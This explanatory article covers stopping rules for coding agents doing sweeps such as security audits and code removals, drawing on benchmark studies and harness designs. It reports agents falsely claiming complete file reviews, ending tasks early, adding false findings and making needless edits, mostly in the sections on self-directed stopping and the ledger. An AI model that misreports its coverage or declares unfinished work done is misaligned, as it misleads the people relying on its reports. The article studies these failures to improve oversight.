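# Stopping rules for open-ended agent tasks such as audits and sweeps

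## What makes a search task open-ended

A sweep is a task of finding every instance of something in a body of material without knowing beforehand how many there are. Examples include security audits, bug hunts and removing an outdated function from a large codebase. Software teams now give much of this work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and act on the results in a loop until something stops them. A sweep has no natural end, so someone has to decide when to stop.

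The task "Fix this failing test" ends when the test passes, and anyone who doubts the result can run the test again. Another task might be "Find every place where user input reaches a shell command." These places are a common kind of security hole, because a user who controls part of a command can often run other commands on the server. An agent may find nine of them, but it can't tell from the ninth whether there is a tenth.

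*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research questions for web-browsing agents, describes the same difficulty outside software. An agent that compiles a list has to judge the list complete "without an explicit termination signal", so it must distinguish items it has not found yet from items that do not exist. When an agent announces that it is done, it is giving its opinion. In *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026), the agent explores until it judges its evidence sufficient or runs out of rounds, and the paper treats that judgement as an internal stopping decision that does not guarantee completeness.

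### Find one, find the best, find all

Dechter's encyclopedia entry *Constraint Satisfaction* distinguishes finding one solution to a set of constraints from finding all solutions or an optimal one. Agent tasks can be divided the same way, and a sweep is a find-all task. Repairing a test is a find-one task, which ends at the first success. Looking for the fastest version of a function is a find-the-best task, which ends when finding a better version seems too unlikely or too slow to be worth continuing.

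The most famous result about when to stop searching is for find-the-best tasks. In the secretary problem, as stated in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989), an employer has one position and a known number of applicants, who arrive in random order. The employer can rank only the applicants seen so far, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and succeeds only by hiring the best one. With many applicants, the best policy is to reject about the first 37% and then hire the next one who is better than all the earlier ones. This policy picks the best applicant about 37% of the time.

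Very little of this carries over to a sweep. The employer knows how many applicants there are, and that is precisely the number a sweep lacks. A second excellent applicant is worth nothing to an employer with one position, whereas every further instance in a sweep adds to those already in hand. Interviews also never overlook anybody. An agent can open the right file and fail to notice the instance in it, so a second look at the same material may pay. (Even the vocabulary misleads: in the secretary literature "recall" means going back to a rejected applicant.)

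One closer match is an exercise in the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* about a manuscript with an unknown number of misprints. Each proofreading costs a fixed sum and catches each remaining misprint with some probability, and each misprint that reaches the printer costs another fixed sum. The solver has to decide when to stop proofreading. The textbook notes that deciding when to stop testing software and sell it is the same problem. The exercise greatly simplifies the task by assuming that the solver knows the probability distribution of the number of misprints from the start.

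Some find-all tasks have a definite end. A text search for every literal occurrence of a function's name has found them all when it reaches the last line of the last file. Dechter distinguishes complete search methods, which work systematically through every possibility, from incomplete ones, which can find solutions but can never prove that none exist. An agent's sweep is incomplete because recognising an instance takes judgement, which can fail.

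Checking every case is rarely practical. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated that a machine multiplying 27-bit numbers would take 30,000 years to try every possible multiplication once. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He proposed using the mechanism's internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, the others must work too. An agent doing a sweep can similarly use the structure of the code to work out where an instance could be. This leaves far fewer places to check, though each still requires judgement.

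### A small sweep, with numbers

Suppose a web application has 300 files, and in 20 places user input reaches a shell command. Those 20 places are the *instances*, and the application's team does not know how many there are. The team sets up a *harness*, the program around the model that assigns work, runs tools and controls whether the search continues. The harness starts a *pass*, one complete attempt at the search in a fresh agent session. A pass can also cover one assigned part of the material. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding bugs across whole repositories, divided 4,468 files from 20 projects into 740 passes.

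A *finding* is anything the agent reports as an instance, and it may be false. In the invented sweep, the agent reports 12 findings on the first pass, and 10 are real. On the second pass it reports 11, but 7 repeat earlier findings, so the pass's *yield*, the number of new findings it adds, is 4. Three of those 4 are real. On the third pass the agent reports 10 findings, all of which it had already reported.

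| | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in this pass | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Yield of this pass | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Distinct findings so far | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Real instances among them | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Precision so far | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Recall so far | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Remainder | 10 | 7 | 7 |

*Precision* is the share of findings that are real instances, here 13 of 16. *Recall* is the share of all real instances that the search has found, here 13 of 20. The *remainder* is the 7 real instances not yet found. Three passes missed them largely because instances differ in *detection probability*, the chance that one pass reports a given instance. Nine passes in ten might report an instance where input from a web form goes straight into a command in the same function, but perhaps one in twenty would report one where the input is first stored in a database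 and a nightly job picks it up from there.

The team sees only the top three rows. It can fill in the next two by checking the 16 findings, which takes some labour, but it cannot fill in the last two. Recall is the number of confirmed instances divided by the total number, which includes the ones nobody has found. With 13 confirmed instances, recall would be 100% if the application contained 13 and 22% if it contained 60, and the log of the three passes could be identical in both cases.

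Researchers who build benchmarks have the same problem. Paina and colleagues took snapshots of 20 repositories from the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent configuration found 20.8% of these bugs, but that is recall against a reference set the researchers call incomplete, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs. They estimate that maintainers will have fixed between 7,200 and 9,400 bugs from the same snapshots within ten years. Some bugs may never be fixed. A panel of language-model judges, which the researchers checked against a human grader, confirmed 84% of the findings that matched nothing in the reference set. The denominator therefore depends on what counts as an instance as well as on how thoroughly people have searched.

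For other kinds of material, people can sometimes build the full list by hand, but *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), a paper on testing search agents, calls this impractical beyond about 100 items. DeepSearchQA can report true recall because people compiled and cross-checked its answer sets in advance, but a team running a real sweep has no such set.

This limits what can serve as a *stopping rule*, a condition for ending the search that can be computed from the observations made so far. "Stop at 95% recall" doesn't qualify, because nobody observes recall. "Stop after two passes with a yield of zero" does, as does "stop when estimated recall reaches 95%", provided the estimate uses only the record of past passes. A rule that qualifies can still stop the search too early. In the invented sweep, stopping at the first pass with zero yield would have left 7 holes open.

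### Too early and too late

A search that stops too early leaves the remaining instances in place, and the resulting harm varies enormously with the task. A leftover call to an outdated function may cause a compiler warning, while a leftover route to the shell may let someone take over the server. Stopping early usually also creates false assurance. Once the team reports that it has found every instance, people stop looking, and they may remove other protections that made sense only while the problem was open. A search can stop too early even when the length of the list is known. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that declares a security review done after 35 of its 50 items.

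Stopping too late wastes money on extra passes and the time of whoever checks the findings. It can also make the list worse, because an agent told to keep looking after it has found every real instance can go on producing plausible false ones. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that, when asked which US states border Maine, correctly gives New Hampshire and then wrongly adds Vermont.

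Their results show both errors at a similar scale. The strongest agent in their January 2026 comparison returned exactly the right set on 66% of prompts. On another 10% it found everything but added wrong items. It got nothing right on 10%, and on the remaining 14% or so it found only some of the answers. Some of these failures had causes other than stopping at the wrong time, such as misreading constraints or being unable to open a file. More searching also does not always lower precision. When Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting, recall against the reference set rose from 5.3% to 17.3% and precision hardly changed.

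Overspending on a search shows up on an invoice within the month, but a team notices a missed instance only when it does damage, if ever. A team that adjusts its stopping rule in response to complaints will therefore tend to stop earlier over time.

### What "am I finished?" is asking

Someone who asks whether a sweep is finished may be asking whether the search has examined everything in scope, how much is probably left to find, or whether the rest is worth the effort of finding it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In the invented sweep, the log may well show that the agent opened all 300 files even though 7 instances remain. A pass that skipped 100 files might have missed nothing, if those files were clean. A team that stops because its budget has run out has decided, perhaps sensibly, not to look for the rest, but stopping for that reason doesn't show whether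 the search covered everything or how much is left.

Checking whether a search has examined everything mostly requires a list of the places where an instance could be and a record of what happened at each. Statistics can't make up for places the search missed, because a file that no pass opens provides no evidence about its contents.

Estimating how much is left to find is a statistical problem that several fields worked on long before coding agents existed. In the early 1940s, after trapping butterflies in Malaya for two years, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) traces the most popular statistical model for such predictions to a 1943 paper by Fisher, Corbet and Williams. A related method, capture-recapture, estimates the size of an animal population from the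 overlap between two catches. If most of the second catch already carries marks from the first, few animals remain unseen.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?". In its software example, the first is the number of bugs that exist and the second is the number that will turn up in a given period. These numbers can differ widely when many bugs are hard to trigger, and a team deciding whether to run another pass mainly needs the second.

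In the 1970s, software engineers developed software reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures testers have recorded over time and extend it to predict how many are still to come.

Sequential analysis, which grew out of weapons testing and industrial quality control in the Second World War, deals with evidence that arrives piece by piece. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) gives a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide between two actions, at risks of error the investigator sets in advance. In a sweep, the two actions could be accepting the result and sending the agent back, and the cases could be a random sample of the code it passed over.

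Deciding whether the rest is worth finding is a problem in optimal stopping, the branch of probability that includes the secretary problem and the proofreading exercise. The field grew out of Wald's work and became a subject of its own in the 1950s and 1960s. Its methods need prices, and the results from PROBE suggest including those of computing and of checking the findings. Moving the model GPT-5.6 Sol from medium to high reasoning effort raised the total cost for all 20 repositories from $678 to $1,185 and found roughly 96 more of the reference bugs, at about $5 each. That figure is rough because each setting was run only once. The higher setting also produced 1,610 more findings. At five minutes each, checking them would take a person more than 130 hours, which at any ordinary wage costs far more than the extra computing.

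## How coding agents stop when left to decide

In most harnesses, a session ends when the model sends a final answer instead of another tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The model therefore decides when to stop, unless it reaches a time or budget limit first. Benchmarks published in 2026 have measured both stopping too early and stopping too late, but few of them use a true sweep as the task, and the evidence on late stopping comes almost entirely from repair jobs.

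### One session for a whole repository

Paina and colleagues made the measurement closest to a real sweep. Their reference set of 2,457 bugs fixed by maintainers makes it possible to compare different ways of running the same search. They drew the set from 13,254 commits (saved changes) in 20 repositories, and 4,296 of those commits fixed bugs. A finding matches a reference bug if a language-model judge decides that repairing the root cause of one would also repair the other. On pairs labelled by experts, about 99% of the judge's matches were correct, and it identified 98% of the true matches. The reference set is less reliable, as the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 bugs they checked by hand.

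The study tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in three set-ups. In the simplest, one session received a whole repository, on average 223 files and 57,000 lines, with an instruction to audit it for bugs. In the second, the harness divided the same files among 740 passes, each with nearly the same short instruction and a list of files to read. The most heavily connected files got a pass each, and the others went in batches, typically of seven files from the same part of the directory tree. The third set-up, the full harness, kept the 740 passes but put the source code into the prompt, along with a description of the project, excerpts from related code elsewhere, and an instruction to report every plausible bug.

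| Model | Set-up | Recall | Precision against the reference set | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One session per repository | 0.6% | 17.4% | 86 | $94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 740 passes, short instruction | 5.3% | 8.0% | 1,656 | $487 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Full harness | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One session per repository | 0.9% | 32.3% | 65 | $1 |
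| GPT-5.6 Luna | 740 passes, short instruction | 5.8% | 8.3% | 1,826 | $18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Full harness | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2,774 | $15 |

A single session reported three or four bugs per repository, or fewer than 100 across all 20. With the same models, dividing the work raised recall from under 1% to 5–6%, and the full harness raised it to nearly 8%. Higher spending alone doesn't explain the gain, since Hound, an earlier security-audit agent, reached only 3.2% recall with GPT-5.6 Luna and cost $129, more than eight times as much as the full harness.

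Precision against the reference set fell sharply as recall rose, but much of that drop reflects gaps in the reference set. Even a search that returned exactly the bugs maintainers will fix over the next five to ten years would score only 26–47% on this measure. The panel of model judges confirmed that most unmatched findings are real bugs. Sonnet 5 did worse than average. It was one of three models for which the panel confirmed only 64–73% of findings, so a fair part of its extra output was probably wrong. The panel judged findings from the full harness, so the true precision of the single sessions is unknown.

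The single sessions may have missed so much because the agent stopped before opening most of the files. It might also have opened them but overlooked the bugs because it was attending to too much code at once, or noticed doubtful cases and decided not to report them. Paina and colleagues compared what each set-up reported, so their comparison can't distinguish early stopping from limited attention.

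The costs are weak evidence that the agents stopped early rather than reading everything inattentively. A whole repository holds on average 37 times as much material as one pass covers, but a Sonnet 5 session on a whole repository cost about $4.70, only seven times as much as one of its passes with the short instruction. For Luna, the ratio was at most about three. Cost is a crude measure of effort because every session has some fixed overhead, but the agents do not seem to have scaled their effort to the size of the job.

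The prompt's wording may also have mattered. In the single sessions, the agent was not told to find every bug, and it was told that an empty list was a valid result. The short instruction for the 740 passes used the same wording, so wording can't explain the jump between the two set-ups. But an agent told to find every bug might have done better in a single session.

### Work left undone

Anthropic calls this kind of early ending "agentic laziness". Its staff report that Claude becomes more prone to it the longer a complex task runs in one context window, the text a model can process at once. They recommend giving each part of the job to a separate agent with a fresh window, which is consistent with the result of dividing the audits. But they give no measured rate, and they offer the security review that ended after 35 of 50 items only as an illustration.

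A long context can't be the only cause of early stopping, because some runs end almost immediately. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a multi-stage research task. The model wrote a hypothesis and a message that it was ready for the next instruction, then stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds without running any experiments.

Models can also report too little when the prompt contains all the code. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model plant one, three, five or nine security flaws of different types in ordinary source files. They then gave five models one file at a time, in a single prompt, and asked for every type of flaw present. On C files, Llama 3.3 70B's recall fell from 94% with one flaw to 46% with nine. The average number it found still rose from about one to about four, so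 it did not stop at a fixed count. Nearly everything it listed was correct.

Pushkar and colleagues call this tendency to return too few answers "count bias", but their evidence has some weak points. On Python files, the same model's recall rose slightly with the number of flaws, from 51% to 59%. The scores are also accurate only if the planting model inserted every flaw it was asked for. All five models are now old, and they answered single prompts instead of working as agents, so the experiment is better evidence about past models than about current agents.

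Newer models still leave instances behind. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, tested seven models on a cleanup job with a known answer. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects, put it back into current versions, and asked agents to find and remove it. Each of the 200 tasks contained on average 257 obsolete lines spread over about 16 files. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven, deleted 76% of those lines on average and fully solved 23% of the tasks. (Solving a task also required not breaking anything else.)

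The agents had an hour per task and no limit on steps. Astra ended all 154 of its unsolved runs by submitting its work as finished, and its runs averaged only 34 steps. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 293 steps and ran out of time in most of its failures, yet it deleted slightly less of the obsolete code than Astra did, 71%. Working longer didn't guarantee a more complete result. On a 40-task subset, Yuan and colleagues also told agents which files contained obsolete code. The share of lines that GPT-6.1 Sol deleted rose from about 70% to 85%, which suggests that it had missed some of them because it hadn't looked in the right files. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained about half as much from the same help, and Qwen3.8-27B gained nothing.

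When an agent leaves work undone, it helps to know whether it could have done it. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven configurations on 120 tasks that each required changes in two or three related repositories. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, solved 42.5%. In 48 of its 69 failures, at least one repository passed all the tests of the new behaviour while another did not.

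The researchers classified about 26 of the 69 failures as cases where the agent did not recognise a necessary change, and two as cases where it recognised one but did not make it. In the other 41, it edited every repository that needed editing but got something wrong. In one of the omissions, the request covered the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library, but the agent changed only the Go version. In another, the agent recognised that a bug needed fixing in two repositories, fixed one, sorted out its test setup and ended the run without fixing the other.

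Wang and colleagues then reran 89 of the tasks with the same prompts but a separate run for each repository. Among the repositories that had failed in the joint runs, 60% of those the agent had left untouched now succeeded, compared with 9% of those it had edited. Evidently the agent could do much of the work it had omitted. However, overall success was 36% for separate runs and 40% for joint ones, even though the separate runs used about three times as many model requests. Separate runs did better on bug fixes and worse on new features, where an agent often needs to see how the other repository behaves. Splitting a sweep into separate runs may cause the same trouble if recognising an instance depends on code in two of the parts.

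### When passing tests end the search

An agent may also stop at a sign of success that covers only part of the job. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, gave agents 314 changes to Java programs and asked them to update the tests. Some tests fail after such a change, which makes them easy to find. Others become stale, meaning they still pass but no longer properly check the changed behaviour. Across seven configurations, agents found on average 68% of the failing tests that needed updating but only 42% of the stale ones.

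In one of these tasks, the change affected how an HTML library indents its output. The agent ran a group of related tests, fixed the one that failed and added a new one. It then ran the full suite, found two more failures in a distant part of the project and fixed those too. The agent finished with all tests passing and enough of the changed code tested. It had missed a test that passes whether the indentation is right or wrong, because the test strips out line breaks before comparing results.

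The prompt told the agent it could stop once the relevant tests passed and adequately covered the changed code, so the agent was following instructions. The example is better evidence about that stopping condition than about the agent's own judgement. Stale tests pass by definition, so the condition can be met while any number of them remain.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect without such a condition. When they replaced the request to clean up obsolete code with a general request to repair the program, the share of obsolete lines that agents deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points in the three models they tested. The share of broken tests agents repaired changed far less. Agents mostly left obsolete code in place once it no longer caused a visible failure.

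### Carrying on after the answer is in hand

In other settings, agents continue long after they have enough information to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built the benchmark ImpasseBench by adding obstacles to solvable repair tasks, such as making the source folder read-only. For each lasting obstacle, they specified in advance what an agent would have to observe to know that only outside help could remove it. With a read-only folder, a refused edit followed by a check of who owns the files is enough. They recorded 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps by eight models.

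When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents collected the necessary evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up the whole budget, even though the basic set-up let agents stop by submitting their work marked as unverified. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell to 17.5.

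The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never exhausted the budget, even without the tool. Kimi K2.5 must have exhausted it in at least 73% of its runs without the tool, since the tool lowered its rate by 73 percentage points. A team therefore can't assume its model behaves like the average. An agent in a sweep also rarely gets evidence as clear as a locked folder, because a pass that finds nothing may have missed something.

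Agents also keep working after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step of ordinary bug-fixing runs and later checked each version against tests the agent could not see. In their main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the code was correct. The newer models they tested did the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 first had a correct version at a median of step 9 and then took a median of 10 more steps, while GPT-6 Luna took 6 more.

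Around half or more of the extra steps were tests and other checks, and an agent that can't see the final tests has good reason to check its work. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what perfect stopping could save. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent broke it with a later edit and the run ended unsolved.

Coding agents often change code when no change is needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Its benchmark, FixedBench, counts any edit outside tests and documentation as a failure. Across five models, agents changed the code in 35–65% of cases. Some never tried to reproduce the bug, and some edited the code even after confirming that the bug was gone. The equivalent error in a sweep would be to invent a finding in a clean file, although FixedBench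 did not test that.

### What the two errors have in common

In both patterns, the amount of work an agent does has little connection with the amount needed. The costs of the single-session audits suggest this, and Shang and colleagues found more direct evidence. Agents modified about 3.6 tests on average when a code change affected only one, and they tended to modify a similar number when it affected many. They therefore make too many edits on small jobs and too few on large ones. Sweeps are especially vulnerable to this problem because nobody can tell the agent in advance how large the job is.

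The wording of instructions strongly affects when agents stop, but changing it can replace one error with the other. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or leave the code alone, GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change in 88.5% of already-fixed cases, up from 60.5%. Telling it to reproduce the bug without mentioning the option to leave the code alone lowered the share to 47.5%. More reasoning effort made no significant difference.

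They then tried the more successful wording on 150 cases in which an earlier repair had failed to fix the bug. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 93.6% of them, up from 77.3% with the plain bug report. These were hard cases, since a weaker model had already failed on each, but the agent was clearly not telling finished work from unfinished work. An instruction to keep searching until nothing remains could instead produce more false findings along with the real ones. None of these experiments tested that instruction on a sweep.

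The handover tool in ImpasseBench offered a better tradeoff than a change of wording. Its main drawback was that agents sometimes handed over too soon when a temporary fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. This happened in ten of roughly 800 such runs, and all ten failed. Nine of them were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The tool probably worked better than the change of wording because its instructions tied stopping to evidence of a lasting fault that the agent could not repair itself.

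Several of these researchers suspect that training is the cause. Chen and colleagues attribute the excess persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues point to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, and note that most of its training tasks require a code change. An agent trained that way would have little practice concluding that no change is needed. The large differences between models fit this explanation, but models also differ in many other ways.

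The idea that agents have a drive to complete the task is still conjecture, and it fits late stopping better than early stopping. It doesn't obviously explain an audit that ends after four findings. Training might reward answers that look complete, and a short list of real bugs might look complete enough, but that is also a guess. Testing the idea would require training the same model with and without tasks in which the right answer is to stop or to keep looking. None of these papers ran that experiment, as they compared prompts, tools and models that were already trained.

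## Fixing the scope and listing the places to check

The first step in a sweep is to turn as much of it as possible into a finite list. A team can often tell an agent how many places to check, even though it can't tell it how many instances to find. If the list has 412 places, the search ends after the 412th, and the harness can count how many are left.

Suppose a company has deprecated its Python function `send_mail`, meaning it has marked the function for removal, and has replaced it with a newer one. To find every use of the old function before deleting it, the company needs more than an ordinary text search.

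### What counts, and in which version

The team first writes down what counts as an instance and settles the borderline cases. Direct calls in the product's own code clearly count. Less obvious cases include a test that swaps in a fake `send_mail`, an example in the documentation, and a third-party library's own function of the same name. If the team leaves these cases open, each agent session will settle them for itself. Two sessions may then disagree about the same line without either having made a mistake, which makes later comparisons between passes unreliable.

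A good definition covers why a place needs changing as well as the name that appears there. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to widen ID numbers from 32 to 64 bits. In its example, one line tests the first bit of a toy's ID by shifting the number 31 places. After the change the line still compiles, but the 31 has to become 63. A sweep for "code that assumes the ID has 32 bits" would include that line, but a sweep for "variables that store the ID in 32 bits" would miss it. *Variant Analysis*, a procedure from the security firm Trail of Bits for finding further instances of a known bug, also starts from why the code is wrong.

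The team also has to fix which version of the code it is checking, because a colleague can add a new call to a file an hour after an agent has cleared it. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) does this by recording the commit and a hash of each file, which is a short value computed from the file's contents. Its program checks the hashes again before it accepts any finding. Freezing the code is impractical when the work takes months, so Ziftci and colleagues had their system rebuild its list every night. A team that sweeps a frozen version needs one last search for places added since the freeze.

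The scope can also be too large to finish. For a very large repository, OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* recommends starting with a single product or service.

### Listing the places

The list should come from a deterministic program, one that always produces the same list from the same code. If an agent makes the list by exploring, nobody knows whether it is complete, so the agent still has no clear point at which to stop adding to it.

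The simplest list is every file in scope. A text search gives smaller places to check, but it also catches comments and unrelated names. In the Google example, a search for `toy_id` also matches `toy_id_processed`. A syntax-tree search parses the code first, so it can tell a call from a comment. A call graph, which records which functions call which, makes it possible to follow indirect uses. For `send_mail`, different routes to the function need different searches:

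| How code reaches the function | Example | Search that can list it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | `send_mail(user)` | Syntax-tree search for calls with that name |
| Alias | `notify = send_mail`, then `notify(user)` elsewhere | Code index that follows references to references |
| Configuration string | `on_signup: "mail.send_mail"` | Text search across every type of file |
| Reflection (looking up a name while the program runs) | `getattr(mail, "send_" + kind)` | Search for every `getattr` call, plus logs from production |
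| Generated code | A template that writes `send_mail(...)` into new files | Text search of the templates and of their output |

Less direct uses of a function are easy to miss. According to *Update from Hell* (2026), agents adapting code to a changed library often replace one removed name but overlook a wrapper, a test's fake version or a second call. Aliases, inheritance and wrappers can also keep an old way of calling a function working after its definition has been deleted, according to *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026).

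Passing tests also don't show that the removal is complete. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) points out that, for larger migrations, an untouched repository can get the same perfect test score as a correctly migrated one. Running the tests after deleting `send_mail` is more informative, but Python reports a missing function only when the line that calls it runs, so a call in untested code would produce no failure.

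Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes a system that combines several of these searches. It starts with a dependency graph from the compilers and adds production logs, which show, for example, whether anyone still requests a web address that leads to a given piece of code. As a fallback, it searches the text of the codebase for names that programs might look up as strings. Engineers reviewing the proposed deletions still catch mistakes, typically because the graph is missing an indirect route to the code. Meta had been running the system for five years by then, so a team's first list will probably miss some routes too.

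### What a wider net costs

A wider search adds places that someone has to judge. Most `getattr` calls in the company's code will have nothing to do with email, but the list must include them all if any might build the name `send_mail`.

Ziftci and colleagues deliberately collected more locations than they needed. Their system found the direct references to an ID, then the references to those references, and so on up to five steps away. Beyond five steps, the list grew long and contained little of relevance. They accepted that the system could miss something further out, and relied on tests and sometimes a gradual release to catch it. An earlier account of Google's work, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), reports that the process still needed a lot of human work because so many of the listed locations were ambiguous.

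Trail of Bits gives a rule for when to stop widening a search pattern. The searcher starts with a pattern that matches only the known bug, loosens one element at a time, reads all the matches after each change, and stops when more than half are false positives. That seems sensible when a person has to read every match, but the pattern can be much wider when a cheap model reads them.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide a list of places a model can check. BugStone-E2E, the IBM system it describes, turns fixes for past vulnerabilities into about a thousand search rules, each naming functions that programmers have misused before. A parser lists every call to those functions, a deterministic filter discards calls that look harmless, and a model judges the rest. On Pillow, a Python image-processing library, the small model gpt-5-mini judged 8,115 candidates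 for about $161, or two cents each. It reported roughly 134 as flaws and rejected more than 98% of the list. A person spending five minutes on each candidate would have needed about 676 hours. Checking the same list with the larger model GPT-5.5 cost about $900.

Filtering keeps such lists manageable. Across 15 codebases, it cut Wu and colleagues' candidates from about 745,000 to 293,000. To build a filter, the model labels a sample of candidates, and an agent turns recurring harmless patterns into simple checks. Any candidate that the checks can't classify stays on the list. In a trial on 979 candidates, the accepted filters kept all 165 that the model had labeled flawed or uncertain. But the filters were built from the same candidates, so the trial can't show how many real flaws they would discard elsewhere.

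### Dividing the list and keeping the ledger

The harness then divides the list into passes. In bug-finding experiments by Paina and colleagues, this raised recall several-fold. They scored each file by its size, number of functions and connections to other files to decide which ones needed their own pass. They grouped the remaining files into batches of at most 60,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which gave between 5 and 90 passes per repository. Wu and colleagues were checking single calls, so they could use smaller units. They grouped candidates only if they came from the same rule and the same file, which averaged six to a batch. Small batches also limit the damage from a bad judgement, because verdicts within a batch tended to change together when Wu and colleagues repeated the scan.

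The harness records progress in a ledger with one row for each place. Every row starts as *unexamined* and changes to *cleared*, *found* or *undecided*. The `send_mail` ledger might finish with 131 rows marked *found*, 268 marked *cleared* and 13 marked *undecided*.

The agent marks a place undecided when the available material isn't enough to settle the question. OpenAI's example is a program that sends a login token to another service to verify its signature. That service's code was outside the approved files, so the candidate stayed marked as needing review. If the only options were cleared and found, the agent would have to guess. The stage can end with rows still undecided, because another look at the same files is unlikely to settle them, but those rows should go to someone who can obtain the missing material.

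The harness should fill in the ledger from its own records of what the agent opened, because agents' accounts of their coverage are unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks that fit in their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file it was asked to review, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as opening a file. In those incomplete runs, 53% of the final reports claimed a complete review and another 28% did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything.

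A tool record proves only that the text reached the model, so the harness should also require a verdict for each row and compare the returned rows with the original list. OpenAI's program stops the review if any candidate is missing, duplicated or unknown. Without this check, failed sessions can disappear from the results. In the workflow scripts that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, an agent that fails or gets stopped returns an empty result, and the example script drops empty results at the end. Dropping them is harmless in a summary, but in a sweep the places assigned to that agent have to stay marked as unexamined.

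This stage of the sweep ends when every row has been examined. Some harnesses use a looser condition. *Security Scan*, a set of instructions for OpenAI's Codex agent, lets a scan finish once every file has either a completion record or an explicit closure, such as "deferred", with a reason. Recording the reason is good practice, but a deferred file is still unexamined. The team should either openly remove it from the scope or treat the stage as unfinished.

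### Flaws that never reached the list

A ledger can be complete while the list behind it is not. Wu and colleagues ran their Pillow scan on an old version of the library, in which people had since found and fixed 21 vulnerabilities. This let them see where the scan lost each one:

| Point in the scan | Places on the list | Known vulnerabilities among them |
|---|---|---|
| Calls matching a rule | 30,594 | 7 of 21 |
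| After the filter | 9,010 | 5 of 21 |
| After merging duplicates | 8,115 | 5 of 21 |

Fourteen of the 21 known vulnerabilities were never on the list, eight of them because no rule covered that type of weakness. For the other six, the rules presumably covered the type but didn't name the function involved. The filter then removed two more, leaving five, so a model that judged all 8,115 candidates perfectly would have found only 24% of the known vulnerabilities. Ten scans of the list found four of the five, and more scans could not have found the other 16 because they weren't on it.

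BugStone did better on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL than it did on Pillow. It found 33 of 64 vulnerabilities that were disclosed later, so at least half of them must have been on its list. Wu and colleagues counted a finding as a match if it was in the right function, which is a fairly loose test. They also ran three other scanning systems on wolfSSL, and all four systems missed 21 of the 64 vulnerabilities. Four of those 21 were in assembly code and a header file that none of the systems could parse. A ledger that starts from the full list of files would at least have shown those files as unexamined.

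A team can repair some of the losses by writing rules for the missing types of weakness. Before judging any places on the list, it can also check whether the list would have included the places where it fixed past bugs. But a better rule for individual calls would not have caught one of the wolfSSL flaws, in which the library could reuse a nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same encryption key. Each call to the encryption function can look correct by itself because the error lies in the relation between successive calls.

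### When a finished ledger is enough

An agent can stop once it has checked every place in the ledger if instances are recognisable by their form, the search lists every place with that form, and the agent can judge each place reliably. Direct calls to `send_mail` nearly meet these conditions. Aliases and configuration strings can meet them too, if the team has searched for the right forms. Google's ID migrations ended this way, when no references were left to process, although the two largest of the 39 migrations still had to be released slowly in case something had gone wrong.

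Reflection is harder to check. The team can list every `getattr` call, but judging one may require knowing every value that `kind` can take at runtime. If many of those calls remain undecided, the team may do better to keep `send_mail` for a while and log each use.

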